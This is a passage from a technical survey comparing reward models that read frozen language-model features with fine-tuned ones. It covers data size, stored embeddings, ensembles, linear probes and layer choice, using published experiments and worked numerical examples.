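In practice the simpler term works best. With 400,000 pairs, the variants performed about equally well. With 40,000, the version that only raises the probability of chosen responses scored 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 71.6% for the version with the full DPO loss. Yang and colleagues made it their default, and these are its accuracies:

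| Training pairs | Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

GRM beat both the frozen model and the plain LoRA model on every test at every data size. It beat LoRA by 1.1 to 2.9 points in distribution and by 6.4 to 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment. With 40,000 pairs, it nearly matched plain LoRA's in-distribution accuracy with ten times as many.

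The comparison with plain LoRA doesn't fully isolate the effect of the text loss, because GRM's default head has a hidden layer of 1,024 units, while the baseline's head is linear if the appendix is right. Two other experiments suggest that the text loss accounts for most of the improvement. When Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the text loss but keeps the larger head, out-of-distribution accuracy fell. They also tested GRM with a linear head on RewardBench. With 40,000 pairs, it raised the average score from 64.5 to 69.5 on the Gemma backbone and from 68.2 to 78.3 on Mistral-7B. With 400,000 pairs, the gains shrank to 3.3 and 3.2 points. The linear head did better than the nonlinear one in three of these four cases and tied with it in the fourth.

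If the text loss helps by keeping the pretrained features intact, any ordinary text should work. Yang and colleagues replaced the chosen responses with an equal amount of generic pretraining text. With 400,000 pairs, the results were nearly the same as GRM's (73.0%, 79.2% and 74.3%). With 40,000 pairs, generic text still beat plain LoRA on every test but trailed GRM by 4.2 points on HHH-Alignment. Preserving the features seems to account for much of the gain, and learning the style of the preference data may add something when labels are scarce. HHH-Alignment has only 221 pairs, so a 4.2-point difference isn't enough to confirm that second effect.

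Random variation between training runs is another source of error. Averaging the scores of three LoRA reward models, each trained on 400,000 pairs with a different random seed, gave 76.8% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 73.4% for a single model. Averaging penalized linear heads on one frozen backbone would gain nothing, since they converge to the same weights whatever the seed.

The text loss also helped when Yang and colleagues trained all the weights. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one epoch on one of the largest open preference datasets. The resulting model scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for an existing reward model with the same backbone and training data. The gap was wider on reasoning, at 92.3 compared with 86.4.

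### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues then tested how well their proxies performed under optimization. They trained the proxies on 20,000 Unified-Feedback pairs relabeled with their gold model. For best-of-n, they sampled up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

With the Mistral-7B backbone, the responses selected with GRM reached an average gold score of about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for those selected with the plain LoRA proxy. The unoptimized policy scores 0 on this scale. For some baselines, the gold score flattened or fell once the KL divergence passed 4, which corresponds to choosing among roughly 150 responses, even though the proxy score kept rising.

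In a harsher, reinforcement-learning test, Yang and colleagues optimized Gemma-2B-it against each proxy with PPO, the standard algorithm for this stage of RLHF, and removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original policy. With the baseline proxies, the gold score began to fall early in training while the proxy score climbed, whereas both scores rose with GRM.

As a check on the result, a different judge, GPT-4o, compared the final policies' answers to 100 prompts. The policy trained against GRM won 68 comparisons and lost 27 when the proxy reward models had a Gemma backbone, and won 73 and lost 21 when they had a Mistral backbone. This check matters most for the Mistral proxies, because the gold model also has a Mistral backbone.

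Yang and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. Overoptimization then got worse for most proxies, but GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not decline significantly. They discuss the optimization experiments only for proxies with unfrozen backbones, so their discussion does not show whether a proxy with a frozen backbone would have resisted overoptimization better than one trained with plain LoRA.

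### A 20-billion-weight backbone with a larger head

Gemma-2B was a small model even in 2024, and theory suggests that freezing should hurt performance less as pretrained features improve. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison on a backbone ten times as large. Its reward model grades questions peer reviewers ask about research papers. Expert annotators labeled 572 question-paper pairs, marking yes or no for whether each question took effort, cited evidence from the paper and was grounded in its content.

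The backbone is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Sharma and colleagues trained a separate head for each criterion, and tried both a standard multilayer perceptron (a small nonlinear network) and a small transformer. They also varied whether the head reads hidden states pooled over the last 50 or 128 output tokens. The figures are the average accuracy over the three criteria:

| Head | Tokens pooled | Frozen backbone | Trainable backbone |
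|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | None | 62% | 63% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Last 50 | 65% | 67% |
| Transformer | None | 69% | 70% |
| Transformer | Last 50 | 72% | 73% |
| Transformer | Last 128 | 71% | 72% |

Unfreezing the backbone added one or two points, while replacing the perceptron with a transformer head added six or seven. Sharma and colleagues kept the backbone frozen in their final reward model and report that training the heads takes less than half an hour on one GPU.

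The one-point gap is too small to interpret. The sampling error on each criterion would be about 2 points even if the test had included all 572 labeled pairs, and the actual test split is smaller. The agreement between the five rows adds little evidence, because they all use the same test questions.

The design also differs from a linear reward model in ways that favour freezing. A transformer head can build new features from the hidden states, so it can make up for some of what a frozen backbone lacks. A few hundred labels is little data for fine-tuning a 20-billion-weight backbone. The heads predict yes-or-no labels for single questions rather than rank two responses.

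Sharma and colleagues also fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b to grade the questions directly, without separate heads, and it reached only 37%. Always giving the more common answer to a yes-or-no question would be right at least half the time, so something probably went wrong in that set-up. The score is therefore a poor benchmark for either method.

### One backbone, different amounts of data

Yao and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B both frozen and unfrozen while testing their sparsity penalty. They used rm-static, which has 76,300 pairs of machine-written responses, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which has human-written responses.

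With every weight trained, the model reached 66.8% accuracy on rm-static and 64.4% on SHP. Yao and colleagues report the frozen accuracies only in a plot against the number of training pairs, over a range that includes 800 and 3,200. As far as the paper describes, the fully fine-tuned runs used no such small subsets. Any difference between the frozen and fully fine-tuned accuracies would therefore reflect both freezing and the far larger number of labels used in full fine-tuning.

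In the experiments, a sparsity penalty on the head helped more when the backbone was frozen. It raised accuracy by at least 3 points there, compared with about 1 point when Yao and colleagues applied the same penalty to the head of a fully fine-tuned model. The larger gain is also more trustworthy, because they set the penalty's strength for the frozen runs in advance, using a formula based on their theory. For full fine-tuning, they tried 13 nonzero strengths and reported the best, which tends to overstate the gain.

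The frozen backbone has more to gain from additional data because 800 training pairs are far too few to determine the 2,048 weights in its head. With 800 pairs, the penalized head used about 92 of those weights on rm-static and about 86 on SHP. With 3,200 pairs, it used about 154 on rm-static and about 147 on SHP.

These counts are weak evidence for the assumption that human preferences depend on only a few entries, because the penalty produces sparse heads whether or not the true reward is sparse. The number of entries in use also rose by about 70% when the data quadrupled. If preferences depended on a small fixed set, the count should eventually level off, but two data sizes aren't enough to tell whether it does.

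The frozen runs still suggest that an unpenalized frozen baseline can understate how well frozen features perform. Adding a penalty, which takes almost no effort, improved results by 3 points or more, nearly the size of the gap between frozen and LoRA models that Yang and colleagues found with 8,000 pairs.

### A frozen encoder compared with a fine-tuned GPT-2

The result most favourable to linear heads comes from Gao and Yang (2026), *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*. Their method creates artificial preference data that protects the privacy of the people in the original data. It needs a simple reward model, so they tested whether a linear one was good enough. On Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers, the linear model reached 66% accuracy and a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 reached 62%.

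The two models had different backbones. Gao and Yang don't name the encoder used in this comparison, but it was most likely their default, bge-large-en-v1.5, a sentence encoder that its developers trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and they don't specify which of its four sizes they used. The 4-point lead could come from a better starting network, from freezing or from both. Separating these effects would take two more runs, one with a linear head on a frozen GPT-2 and one that fine-tunes the encoder.

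The result shows that the choice of pretrained network can matter more than whether a developer fine-tunes it. A developer with little computing power might do better by training a linear head on a good encoder than by fully fine-tuning a weak language model.

Gao and Yang's main method compresses the features much further, reducing each embedding difference to 20 numbers. It then groups the pairs into five clusters and fits a separate linear reward model to each. They varied the number of dimensions on OpenAssistant, a dataset of about 14,000 pairs, and measured how often GPT-4o preferred the answers of a language model trained on the resulting artificial data. The win rate was 11.0% with 10 dimensions, 11.9% with 20 and 11.5% with 30, differences about as large as the variation between random seeds. Removing the compression made the results worse.

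The method adds noise to protect privacy, and the noise does more damage in a larger space, so compression would help even if the discarded directions held useful information. The result therefore may not mean that a few directions contain most of the preference signal. The win rates also depend on the language model that writes the candidate answers.

### Freezing the lower layers only

*Tiny Reward Models* froze only lower layers, to preserve general language features while the upper layers adapted to the task. Its backbones are versions of ModernBERT, an encoder that reads text in both directions. The 400-million-weight version scored 91.2% on the reasoning part of RewardBench and 89.3% on the safety part. A 70-billion-weight reward model scored 90.6% on reasoning and 92.8% on safety.

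The paper reports no run that changes only the number of frozen layers. The DoRA settings varied along with it, and the paper leaves separate tests of each technique to future work, so the good scores can't be attributed to freezing. Those scores also come from specialist models, each trained on data for one domain. A single 400-million-weight model trained on all the domains at once scored 76.7% on reasoning and 79.2% on safety.

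The comparison with the larger model has another flaw. These small models read both responses together and fill in a blank with the number of the better one, whereas a reward model on RewardBench normally scores each response without seeing the other. Comparing the responses directly may make the task easier. The small models also don't give a single response its own score, so developers couldn't use them directly as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

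The paper's early experiments included a conventional classification head on the hidden states, applied to either a special summary token or the average over all tokens. It performed worse than the fill-in-the-blank format, which reuses the encoder's pretrained output layer. GRM also keeps the pretrained output layer, though for a different purpose, and in both cases the models that kept it did better than those with only a new, randomly initialized head.

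## Reward models trained on stored embeddings

A frozen backbone gives the same hidden state for a given response in every training run, so researchers only have to compute it once. They can save the hidden states to disk and train any number of reward models on them without running the language model again. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reusing Embeddings* that research on reward models should generally work this way.

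### The workflow and what it saves

Their pipeline starts from the two parts of Anthropic-HH, Helpful and Harmless, with 40,000 prompts each. A language model writes ten responses to every prompt, and a gold reward model scores them. Gemma-2B then embeds each prompt and response together as a vector of 2,048 numbers, which is stored with the gold score. The test set has 2,000 prompts with 500 responses each. For one part of the dataset and one response-writing model, the training and test embeddings total 1.4 million vectors, or about 11.5 GB at four bytes per number.

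Training uses only these files. The researcher draws pairs of responses, labels each pair from the gold scores and fits a small model to the embeddings. Sun and colleagues used a three-layer neural network with 256 hidden units, which has about 590,000 weights, and LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. They timed both against fine-tuned language models, with 10,000 training samples and 4,000 test samples:

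| Reward model | CPU | GPU (Tesla V100) |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM on stored embeddings | 8 seconds | not reported |
| Three-layer network on stored embeddings | 28 seconds | 33 seconds |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | over 2 hours | 879 seconds |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA | not reported | 4,755 seconds |

The LoRA run took 170 times as long as training the small network on a CPU, but the small network's 28 seconds can't include computing the embeddings, which requires running Gemma-2B. Sun and colleagues estimate that 6 million passes through a model of this size can take more than 100 hours on a V100. At that rate, embedding the 20,000 responses in 10,000 pairs takes at least 20 minutes, so training a single reward model on embeddings is at most four times as fast as the LoRA run. The speedup approaches 170 times only when many runs share the same embeddings.

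Reusing embeddings matters even more for testing. Choosing the best of 500 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, for three response-writing models and two datasets, means scoring 6 million responses. A fine-tuned reward model has to process all of them again whenever its training changes. With stored embeddings, a test on one dataset and one response-writing model takes about a minute.

Sun and colleagues also argue that scoring adds almost no computation in deployment, because a language model already computes embeddings as it generates a response. That holds only if the same model writes the response and supplies the embedding. In their experiments, Gemma-2B embeds responses written by Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, so each response needs an extra pass through Gemma-2B.

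### Accuracy compared with fine-tuned models

To see when reward models trained on stored embeddings are good enough, Sun and colleagues varied the number of labeled pairs from 500 to 10,000 and added errors to the labels at rates of about 5%, 30%, 40% and 45%. Errors were more common on pairs with similar gold scores, as human mistakes probably are. For each reward model, the researchers measured the best-of-500 reward and the rank correlation between its ordering of the 500 responses and the gold model's.

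The models trained on embeddings beat fine-tuned GPT-2 in every condition, and their results varied less between runs. They matched or beat Gemma-2B with LoRA when labels were few or very noisy, and they matched it on Harmless throughout. On Helpful they fell behind because the LoRA model gained more from additional and cleaner labels.

Training in the noisiest condition is similar to training on very little data. If errors fell evenly on all pairs, a label with a 45% chance of being wrong would carry 0.007 bits of information, compared with 0.71 bits at a 5% error rate, so 10,000 of the noisier labels would carry about as much information as 100 of the others. The small models' good results under heavy noise are therefore mostly the same finding as their good results with few labels, and both fit the theory that frozen features help most when data are scarce.

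The label noise in real preference data falls between the levels in the cleaner conditions. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's labelers implies that a labeler disagrees with the more popular choice 16% to 27% of the time. On Helpful, that is towards the end of the noise range where fine-tuning did better.

The comparison with GPT-2 gives little evidence about the effect of freezing, because the small models take embeddings from Gemma-2B, a newer network with roughly three times as many weights. Only the Gemma-2B comparison uses the same backbone on both sides, and its baseline is a rank-8 LoRA model, not a fully fine-tuned one. Sun and colleagues trained no larger baseline, but they repeated the comparison on responses from the two larger models and found the same pattern.

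Both small models are nonlinear. The three-layer network has almost 300 times as many weights as a linear head on the same embeddings. A linear head would probably do no better than the network with thousands of labels, but it might do better with 500 because it has less capacity to overfit.

The labels may favour fine-tuning, because the gold reward models that produced them are themselves fine-tuned language models. However, the errors added to the labels depend only on the gap between gold scores, whereas people also disagree systematically, for example over how long an answer should be. Yang and colleagues used ordinary preference labels in their in-distribution test and found that the LoRA model did better even with 8,000 pairs, though their small learning rate may have worsened the frozen model's results.

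### Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight model

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, ran a closer test of full fine-tuning. They started with 1,000 preference pairs and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained all of its weights, a LoRA version, and a small nonlinear network on its frozen embeddings. To enlarge the training set up to eightfold, they had the language model write more responses and labeled them with an existing reward model. The score is the average gold reward of the best of 16 responses, on Anthropic-HH and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries:

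| What was trained | Anthropic-HH, 1,000 pairs | Anthropic-HH, 8 times the data | TL;DR, 1,000 pairs | TL;DR, 8 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| LoRA | 1.28 | 1.61 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| Small network on embeddings | 1.43 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |

With 1,000 pairs, the small network nearly matched full fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH and beat it on TL;DR. With eight times as many pairs, full fine-tuning did better on both datasets. Sun and colleagues found a similar crossover on Helpful, with a different backbone and a different gold model. Tao and colleagues don't report how much these baselines varied across runs, so the gaps of 0.06 and 0.09 at 1,000 pairs could be noise.

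On Anthropic-HH, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning at every data size and did worse than the small network. Comparisons that use LoRA in place of full fine-tuning, including those by Sun and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, may therefore understate how well full fine-tuning can perform.

Tao and colleagues then enlarged the dataset without writing any text. Their method, LENS, trains a variational autoencoder, which compresses each embedding into a distribution over a few numbers (16 in their experiments) and reconstructs the embedding from a sample. An extra loss term pushes preferred and rejected responses apart in the compressed space. LENS adds a little random noise to the compressed version of a response, decodes the result into a new embedding and gives it the original's label. It then pairs preferred embeddings, real or synthetic, with rejected ones.

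They prove that a synthetic pair keeps its order if the original pair's score gap is large enough. For the best possible small network, the gap shrinks by at most a term proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{k}$ plus a term proportional to the reconstruction error, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $k$ is the number of compressed dimensions.

With eight times the data, a small network trained this way scored 2.20 on Anthropic-HH and 1.48 on TL;DR, higher than full fine-tuning on the enlarged text dataset. Creating the data and training took 0.4 hours instead of 5.2. Simply adding noise to the embeddings gave almost no benefit, so the compressed space matters.

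The synthetic pairs contain no new judgments about responses, so the method works more like a regularizer, forcing the network to score nearby embeddings alike. The rise from 1.43 to 2.20 on the same 1,000 real pairs suggests that the ordinary small network was far from the best readout of those embeddings. Yao and colleagues' sparsity penalty similarly improved their frozen models. Better regularization might also help a fully fine-tuned model, so the result doesn't show which approach can ultimately perform better.

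### Reproducing the benefit of ensembles

Training on stored embeddings takes so little compute that it allows experiments few research teams could run with fine-tuned models. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023, and Ahmed and colleagues in 2024, that averaging several reward models reduces overoptimization. Sun and colleagues tried to reproduce this with ensembles of ten LightGBM models and ensembles of ten three-layer networks. They covered two tasks, three response-writing models, four error rates and five data sizes, and repeated everything five times. Training all 12,000 models took 22 hours on one 128-core CPU server. At 4,755 seconds each, the same number of LoRA runs would take nearly two years on one GPU.

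The ensembles clearly outperformed single models. The benefit shrank as the labels got cleaner, and LightGBM gained more than the neural networks.

Averaging helps because best-of-n looks for overrated responses. Suppose 500 responses are equally good and a reward model's errors follow a normal distribution. The highest-scoring response will then be overrated by about 3 standard deviations. If each of $m$ models has error variance $v$ and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, their average has error variance

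$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to $0.55v$, and the top response is overrated by about 2.3 times the original standard deviation. Adding models can't reduce the variance below $\rho v$, because averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share.

All ten models in these ensembles use the same embeddings, so they share any error that comes from Gemma-2B. If two responses of different quality have nearly the same embedding, every model is likely to misjudge them in the same way. Fully fine-tuned models trained with different random seeds have different backbones and may make more varied errors, so combining them could help more. Yang and colleagues' three-seed LoRA ensemble outperformed a single model, but nobody has measured how much of that gain comes from differences between the backbones.

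The reproduction therefore supports the narrow claim that averaging reduces the errors a small readout picks up from limited and noisy labels. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to conservative modeling, not to the scaling laws that Gao and colleagues found for fine-tuned reward models. Sun and colleagues have good evidence that ensembles can help when the language model stays the same size, but they can't show that fine-tuned ensembles help through the same mechanism.

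Stored embeddings also limit the test to best-of-n, because in reinforcement learning the policy keeps generating new responses and the backbone has to process each one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* updates only the head during reinforcement learning, which avoids training the backbone but still requires running it. The paper justifies this approach partly by citing earlier studies in which retraining only the last layer on a small dataset made neural networks more robust.

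### Choosing which pairs to label

A small model that retrains in minutes can also guide the collection of labels. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, used the same data design to decide which pairs an annotator should judge next. Their method comes from the classical statistics of experimental design and treats the last layer of the small network as a linear head. For a linear head with features $\Phi$, the information that a set of labeled pairs gives about the weights is the matrix

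$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i (\Phi_{i,1}-\Phi_{i,2})(\Phi_{i,1}-\Phi_{i,2})^\top\, p_i(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the first response wins. The method picks pairs that make the determinant of this matrix large. Suppose there are two features and the first pair differs by $(1,0)$ with $p = 0.5$. A second pair that also differs by $(1,0)$ leaves the determinant at zero, since it gives no information about the second weight. A pair that differs by $(0,1)$ raises the determinant to 0.0625 if $p = 0.5$, but only to 0.0225 if $p = 0.9$, because the outcome was already easy to predict.

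Shen and colleagues compared this method with seven others on responses from three language models, using five random seeds. This method and a variant that also counts earlier labels performed best and were the most stable. Small batches of 125 labels worked better than large ones, but they are practical only when retraining takes little compute. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made nearly all the methods more efficient. Such comparisons also fix the constant that could otherwise be added to all of a prompt's rewards without changing comparisons within that prompt.

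Shen and colleagues didn't test fine-tuned reward models, so their results don't show whether a frozen backbone with well-chosen labels could outperform one. They acknowledge as a limitation that the method depends on how informative the embeddings are, and they suspect that it works because the embeddings are already close to linear features of the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, places both this work and the reuse of embeddings within the theory of linear Bradley-Terry models, although the networks in both are nonlinear.

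### Storing more than the last vector

The standard workflow keeps one vector per response and discards the rest of what the backbone computed. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, read the hidden states of every layer at every token, taken from the same model that wrote the answer. Their method, SWIFT, uses one linear map to compute a score $r_t$ for each token and another to compute a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The reward is the weighted average

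$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

The gate lets the model count important tokens more than others. If one token has a score of 2 and a gate of 0.9, and another has a score of $-3$ and a gate of 0.1, the reward is 1.5, while a plain average would give $-0.5$. For Llama-3.1-8B, the whole readout has about 270,000 weights.

Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight answers each, to predict whether an answer was correct. They compared it in best-of-n selection with six reward models of 7 to 13 billion weights, and with one of those models after further fine-tuning on the same answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, SWIFT selected a correct answer 57.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.9% for the best of the six and 51.1% for the further fine-tuned model. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, SWIFT beat the further fine-tuned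 model by only 0.6 points.

SWIFT used the hidden states of the model that wrote each answer, which can reflect how confident that model was, whereas the other reward models received only the text. Its gain may come from this extra information and not from freezing the backbone. SWIFT also needs retraining for every response-writing model, and it predicts correctness, which has a definite answer in mathematics, instead of human preference.

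A reward model that reads all of the backbone's hidden states would need about 135 MB of stored inputs for a 500-token answer, at two bytes per number, compared with 8 KB for a single final vector. Guo and colleagues found that using four of the 33 sets of hidden states gave nearly the same average accuracy as using all of them (74.5% compared with 74.6%), which cuts storage by a factor of about eight.

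### The case for training everything

Sun and colleagues give two arguments against their position. First, deep learning owes much of its success to training whole networks end to end, with pretraining followed by fine-tuning for each task. Second, computing keeps getting cheaper, so the savings may matter less over time, and they accept that their recommendation may hold only for a limited time. They also acknowledge that today's embeddings are designed mainly for text generation, and that fine-tuning can do better when labels are plentiful and clear. They propose training general-purpose embeddings for reward modeling, which researchers could compute once and share, though the backbone would then no longer be a plain language model.

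Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, question whether richer embeddings always help. When a dataset combines many people's preferences, the majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no single score can reproduce such a cycle. They show that a reward model's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the best possible loss, is exactly the sum of an embedding loss, which comes from responses the embedding fails to distinguish, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences no single score can fit. A richer embedding lowers the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by exposing more cycles.

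In an example adapted from theirs, response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. If the embedding gives all three responses the same vector, their scores must be equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its excess loss is 0.057 per pair, all of it embedding loss. If the embedding separates the responses, their scores can differ, but equal scores still minimize the loss. The excess loss is again 0.057 per pair, but all of it is now agreement cost.

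As the example suggests, a richer embedding is no worse for an ideal head, which can ignore the extra detail, but it can hurt when the head learns from limited data or training falls short of the optimum. Dong and colleagues tested two pretrained sentence encoders on three real preference datasets and found that an intermediate embedding size often gave the lowest total loss. They also proved that training the embedding and the reward together is not guaranteed to reach the best trade-off. This is weak evidence against fine-tuning, which did better in Tao and colleagues' experiments once there was enough data. The result is more useful to someone with stored embeddings, who can try several compressed sizes on a CPU and keep the one that does best on held-out pairs.

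## What a linear head can read from a frozen model

Interpretability researchers test what information a network holds by training linear classifiers, called linear probes, on its hidden states. A probe that picks the preferred response in a pair is a frozen-backbone reward model, so probing studies show how much preference signal a linear head can extract. These studies also vary choices that most of the comparisons so far held fixed, such as which layer supplies the hidden states and which pairs the head trains on.

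### Preference accuracy of probes on text

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained probes on three small language models and three preference datasets. They tested each model after pretraining alone and again after preference optimization, which trains the language model itself to favour preferred responses. In the UltraFeedback and Nectar datasets, AI models judged the responses.

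| Backbone | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, pretrained | 58.2% | 62.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, preference-optimized | 57.7% | 62.8% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, pretrained | 61.5% | 60.2% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, preference-optimized | 61.0% | 62.3% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, pretrained | 57.7% | 62.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, preference-optimized | 59.4% | 60.0% | 76.3% |

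Probe accuracy varies by about 20 points across datasets. Preference optimization changes it by at most about 2 points, which is within the uncertainty of the estimates, so most of the signal these probes use was already present after pretraining. Response length may explain part of the high accuracy on Nectar, because the probes' mistakes there fall on pairs whose responses differ in length.

The accuracy ceiling on Anthropic-HH is higher than the rate at which human annotators agree with each other, which is about 63%. As with the InstructGPT labelers, a predictor that always picks the more popular response could match a given annotator more often than that, here up to 75% of the time. Galatolo and Beloucif therefore understate the ceiling when they argue from the agreement rate that about 60% is close to it. Gao and Yang's linear model on a frozen encoder reached 66% on the same data.

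Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, ran a more careful test on Anthropic-HH. The backbone was Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that applies the same 48 layers four times to every token. Kirin averaged the hidden states over the last 384 tokens of each conversation, trained on 32,000 pairs and tested on 8,000 others:

| Method | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
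| Pick the longer response | 51.8% |
| Logistic regression on differences in length and hidden-state size | 52.9% |
| Linear probe | 61.5% |
| Small nonlinear network | 64.9% |

The same length-and-size rule scored 53.2% on a sibling model, Ouro-RLTT. The probe uses more than these surface features, although it could still rely on length in ways that the simple rules don't capture. Adding the hidden states from the other three passes through the layers didn't help (60.6%).

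The nonlinear network's 3.4-point lead overstates what nonlinearity adds, because the network's input was hidden states compressed from 2,048 numbers to 512. A linear probe on the same 512 numbers reached 62.5%, so compression alone added about a point. Yao and colleagues' sparsity penalty similarly improved their frozen models.

Kirin also tested whether a reward model loses accuracy by scoring each response separately. A network that read both responses at once reached 65.6%, which was 0.7 points higher than separate scoring (95% interval 0.0 to 1.4), so any loss is small. Kirin didn't fine-tune Ouro on the same pairs, so the results don't show how much freezing reduced accuracy.

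### The errors behind a withdrawn 95.2%

An earlier version of Kirin's paper reported much higher figures, 95.2% for a nonlinear evaluator that read both responses and 84.5% for a linear probe. Kirin has withdrawn both.

The 95.2% came from the order of the responses. Kirin trained the evaluator with the two responses in random order but always tested it with the preferred one first. The evaluator had learned a constant bias of about 1.26 towards whichever response came first. Suppose that, judging by content alone, it favours the rejected response by 0.5. With the preferred response first, its score is $-0.5 + 1.26 = 0.76$, which is positive, so the test counts the answer as correct. With the order reversed, the score is $0.5 + 1.26 = 1.76$, which favours the rejected response. Taking half the difference between the two scores cancels the bias and gives $-0.5$, which reveals the mistake.

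In a rerun, the evaluator scored 94.9% with the preferred response first and 19.2% with it second. Averaging over both orders gave 64.7%. Response order can't affect an ordinary reward model, because it scores each response separately.

The 84.5% came from test data that leaked into training. Each pair supplied two rows, the difference between the hidden states and the same difference with its sign flipped. Kirin then split the rows at random, so many test rows were exact negatives of training rows. A linear probe without a constant term that classifies a row correctly must also classify its negative correctly. A related leak pushed a probe that scored single responses down to 21.75%, far below chance. Most test responses had their partner in the training set, with the same conversation and the opposite label, and the probe tended to predict the partner's label.

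The second version of the paper fixed those problems but introduced another, which lowered the measured accuracy. It kept only the first 384 tokens of long conversations, but the two conversations in a pair differ only in the final response. As a result, 649 of the 8,000 test pairs had identical inputs, and the test counted all of them as errors. The reported accuracy was 56.5%, but it was 61.5% without those pairs.

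### Which layer to read

The choice of layer matters more with a frozen backbone, because the last layer has not been fine-tuned for the task. Galatolo and Beloucif found that probe accuracy peaks in the middle-to-late layers, around layer 15 of 28 for Qwen 3 0.6B on Nectar. They recommend a layer between half and two thirds of the way through the network when there is no validation data.

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, used UltraFeedback to probe every layer of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The signal was strongest in the early-middle or middle-late layers, depending on the model. They also trained their probes on differences and sign-flipped differences, and they don't say in their description of the method whether they kept the two rows of a pair on the same side of the split. If they didn't, the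 leak that Kirin describes would inflate the accuracies.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* gives the most detailed results on depth. Its backbones are Qwen3-VL models, which read both images and text, in four sizes. The reward head is linear and has no constant term. It reads the average hidden state over the response's tokens, taken from a layer $k$ steps below the top of an $N$-layer network:

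$$s_w(x,q,y) = w \cdot \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y} h_t^{(N-k)}$$

Here $x$ is an image, $q$ a prompt and $y$ a response. The smallest model's head has 2,048 weights. The researchers also tested GLM-4.1V-9B, a model from another family:

| Backbone | Layers | Best layer, counted down from the top | Height in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 28 | 4 | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36 | 6 | 83% |
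| Qwen3-VL 8B | 36 | 12 | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 64 | 12 | 81% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 40 | 12 | 70% |

No simple rule fits these depths. The 4B and 8B models have the same number of layers, but their accuracy peaks at different layers, though it is nearly flat for several layers around each peak.

On the 4B model, reading the best layer instead of the last raised accuracy by 5.8 points (57.5% to 63.3%) on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, a public test set. The researchers had chosen the layer using those same categories, which tends to exaggerate the gain. On VL-RewardBench, which they did not use to choose the layer, the gain was 2.1 points (65.9% to 68.0%). The GLM model gained 6.4 points on Multimodal RewardBench overall but only 0.4 on VL-RewardBench. An intermediate layer seems to be better than the last, but by less than the Multimodal RewardBench gains.

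A likely reason is that a language model's last layers reshape the hidden states to predict the next token, which can obscure information about the whole response. Yang and colleagues' frozen reward models presumably read the last layer, as standard reward models do. If so, part of LoRA's 3.9-point lead over them with 8,000 pairs may come from a poor choice of layer.

Small tests can also lead to the wrong choice of layer and pooling method. In quick tests on stored hidden states, reading only the last token did better than averaging at three of the four sizes, but in the one full training run that compared them, it did 7.5 points worse.

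### A linear head trained on edited captions

The training pairs in this study contain no human preference labels. The preferred response is a caption from a set of 70,000, and the rejected one is usually an altered copy of it. One kind of edit changes "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Others shuffle the sentences or attach the end of another image's caption. In a small share of pairs, the rejected response is simply another image's caption. A program can build 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one CPU core. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss in groups of eight pairs and compares every preferred caption with every rejected one, for 64 comparisons per group.

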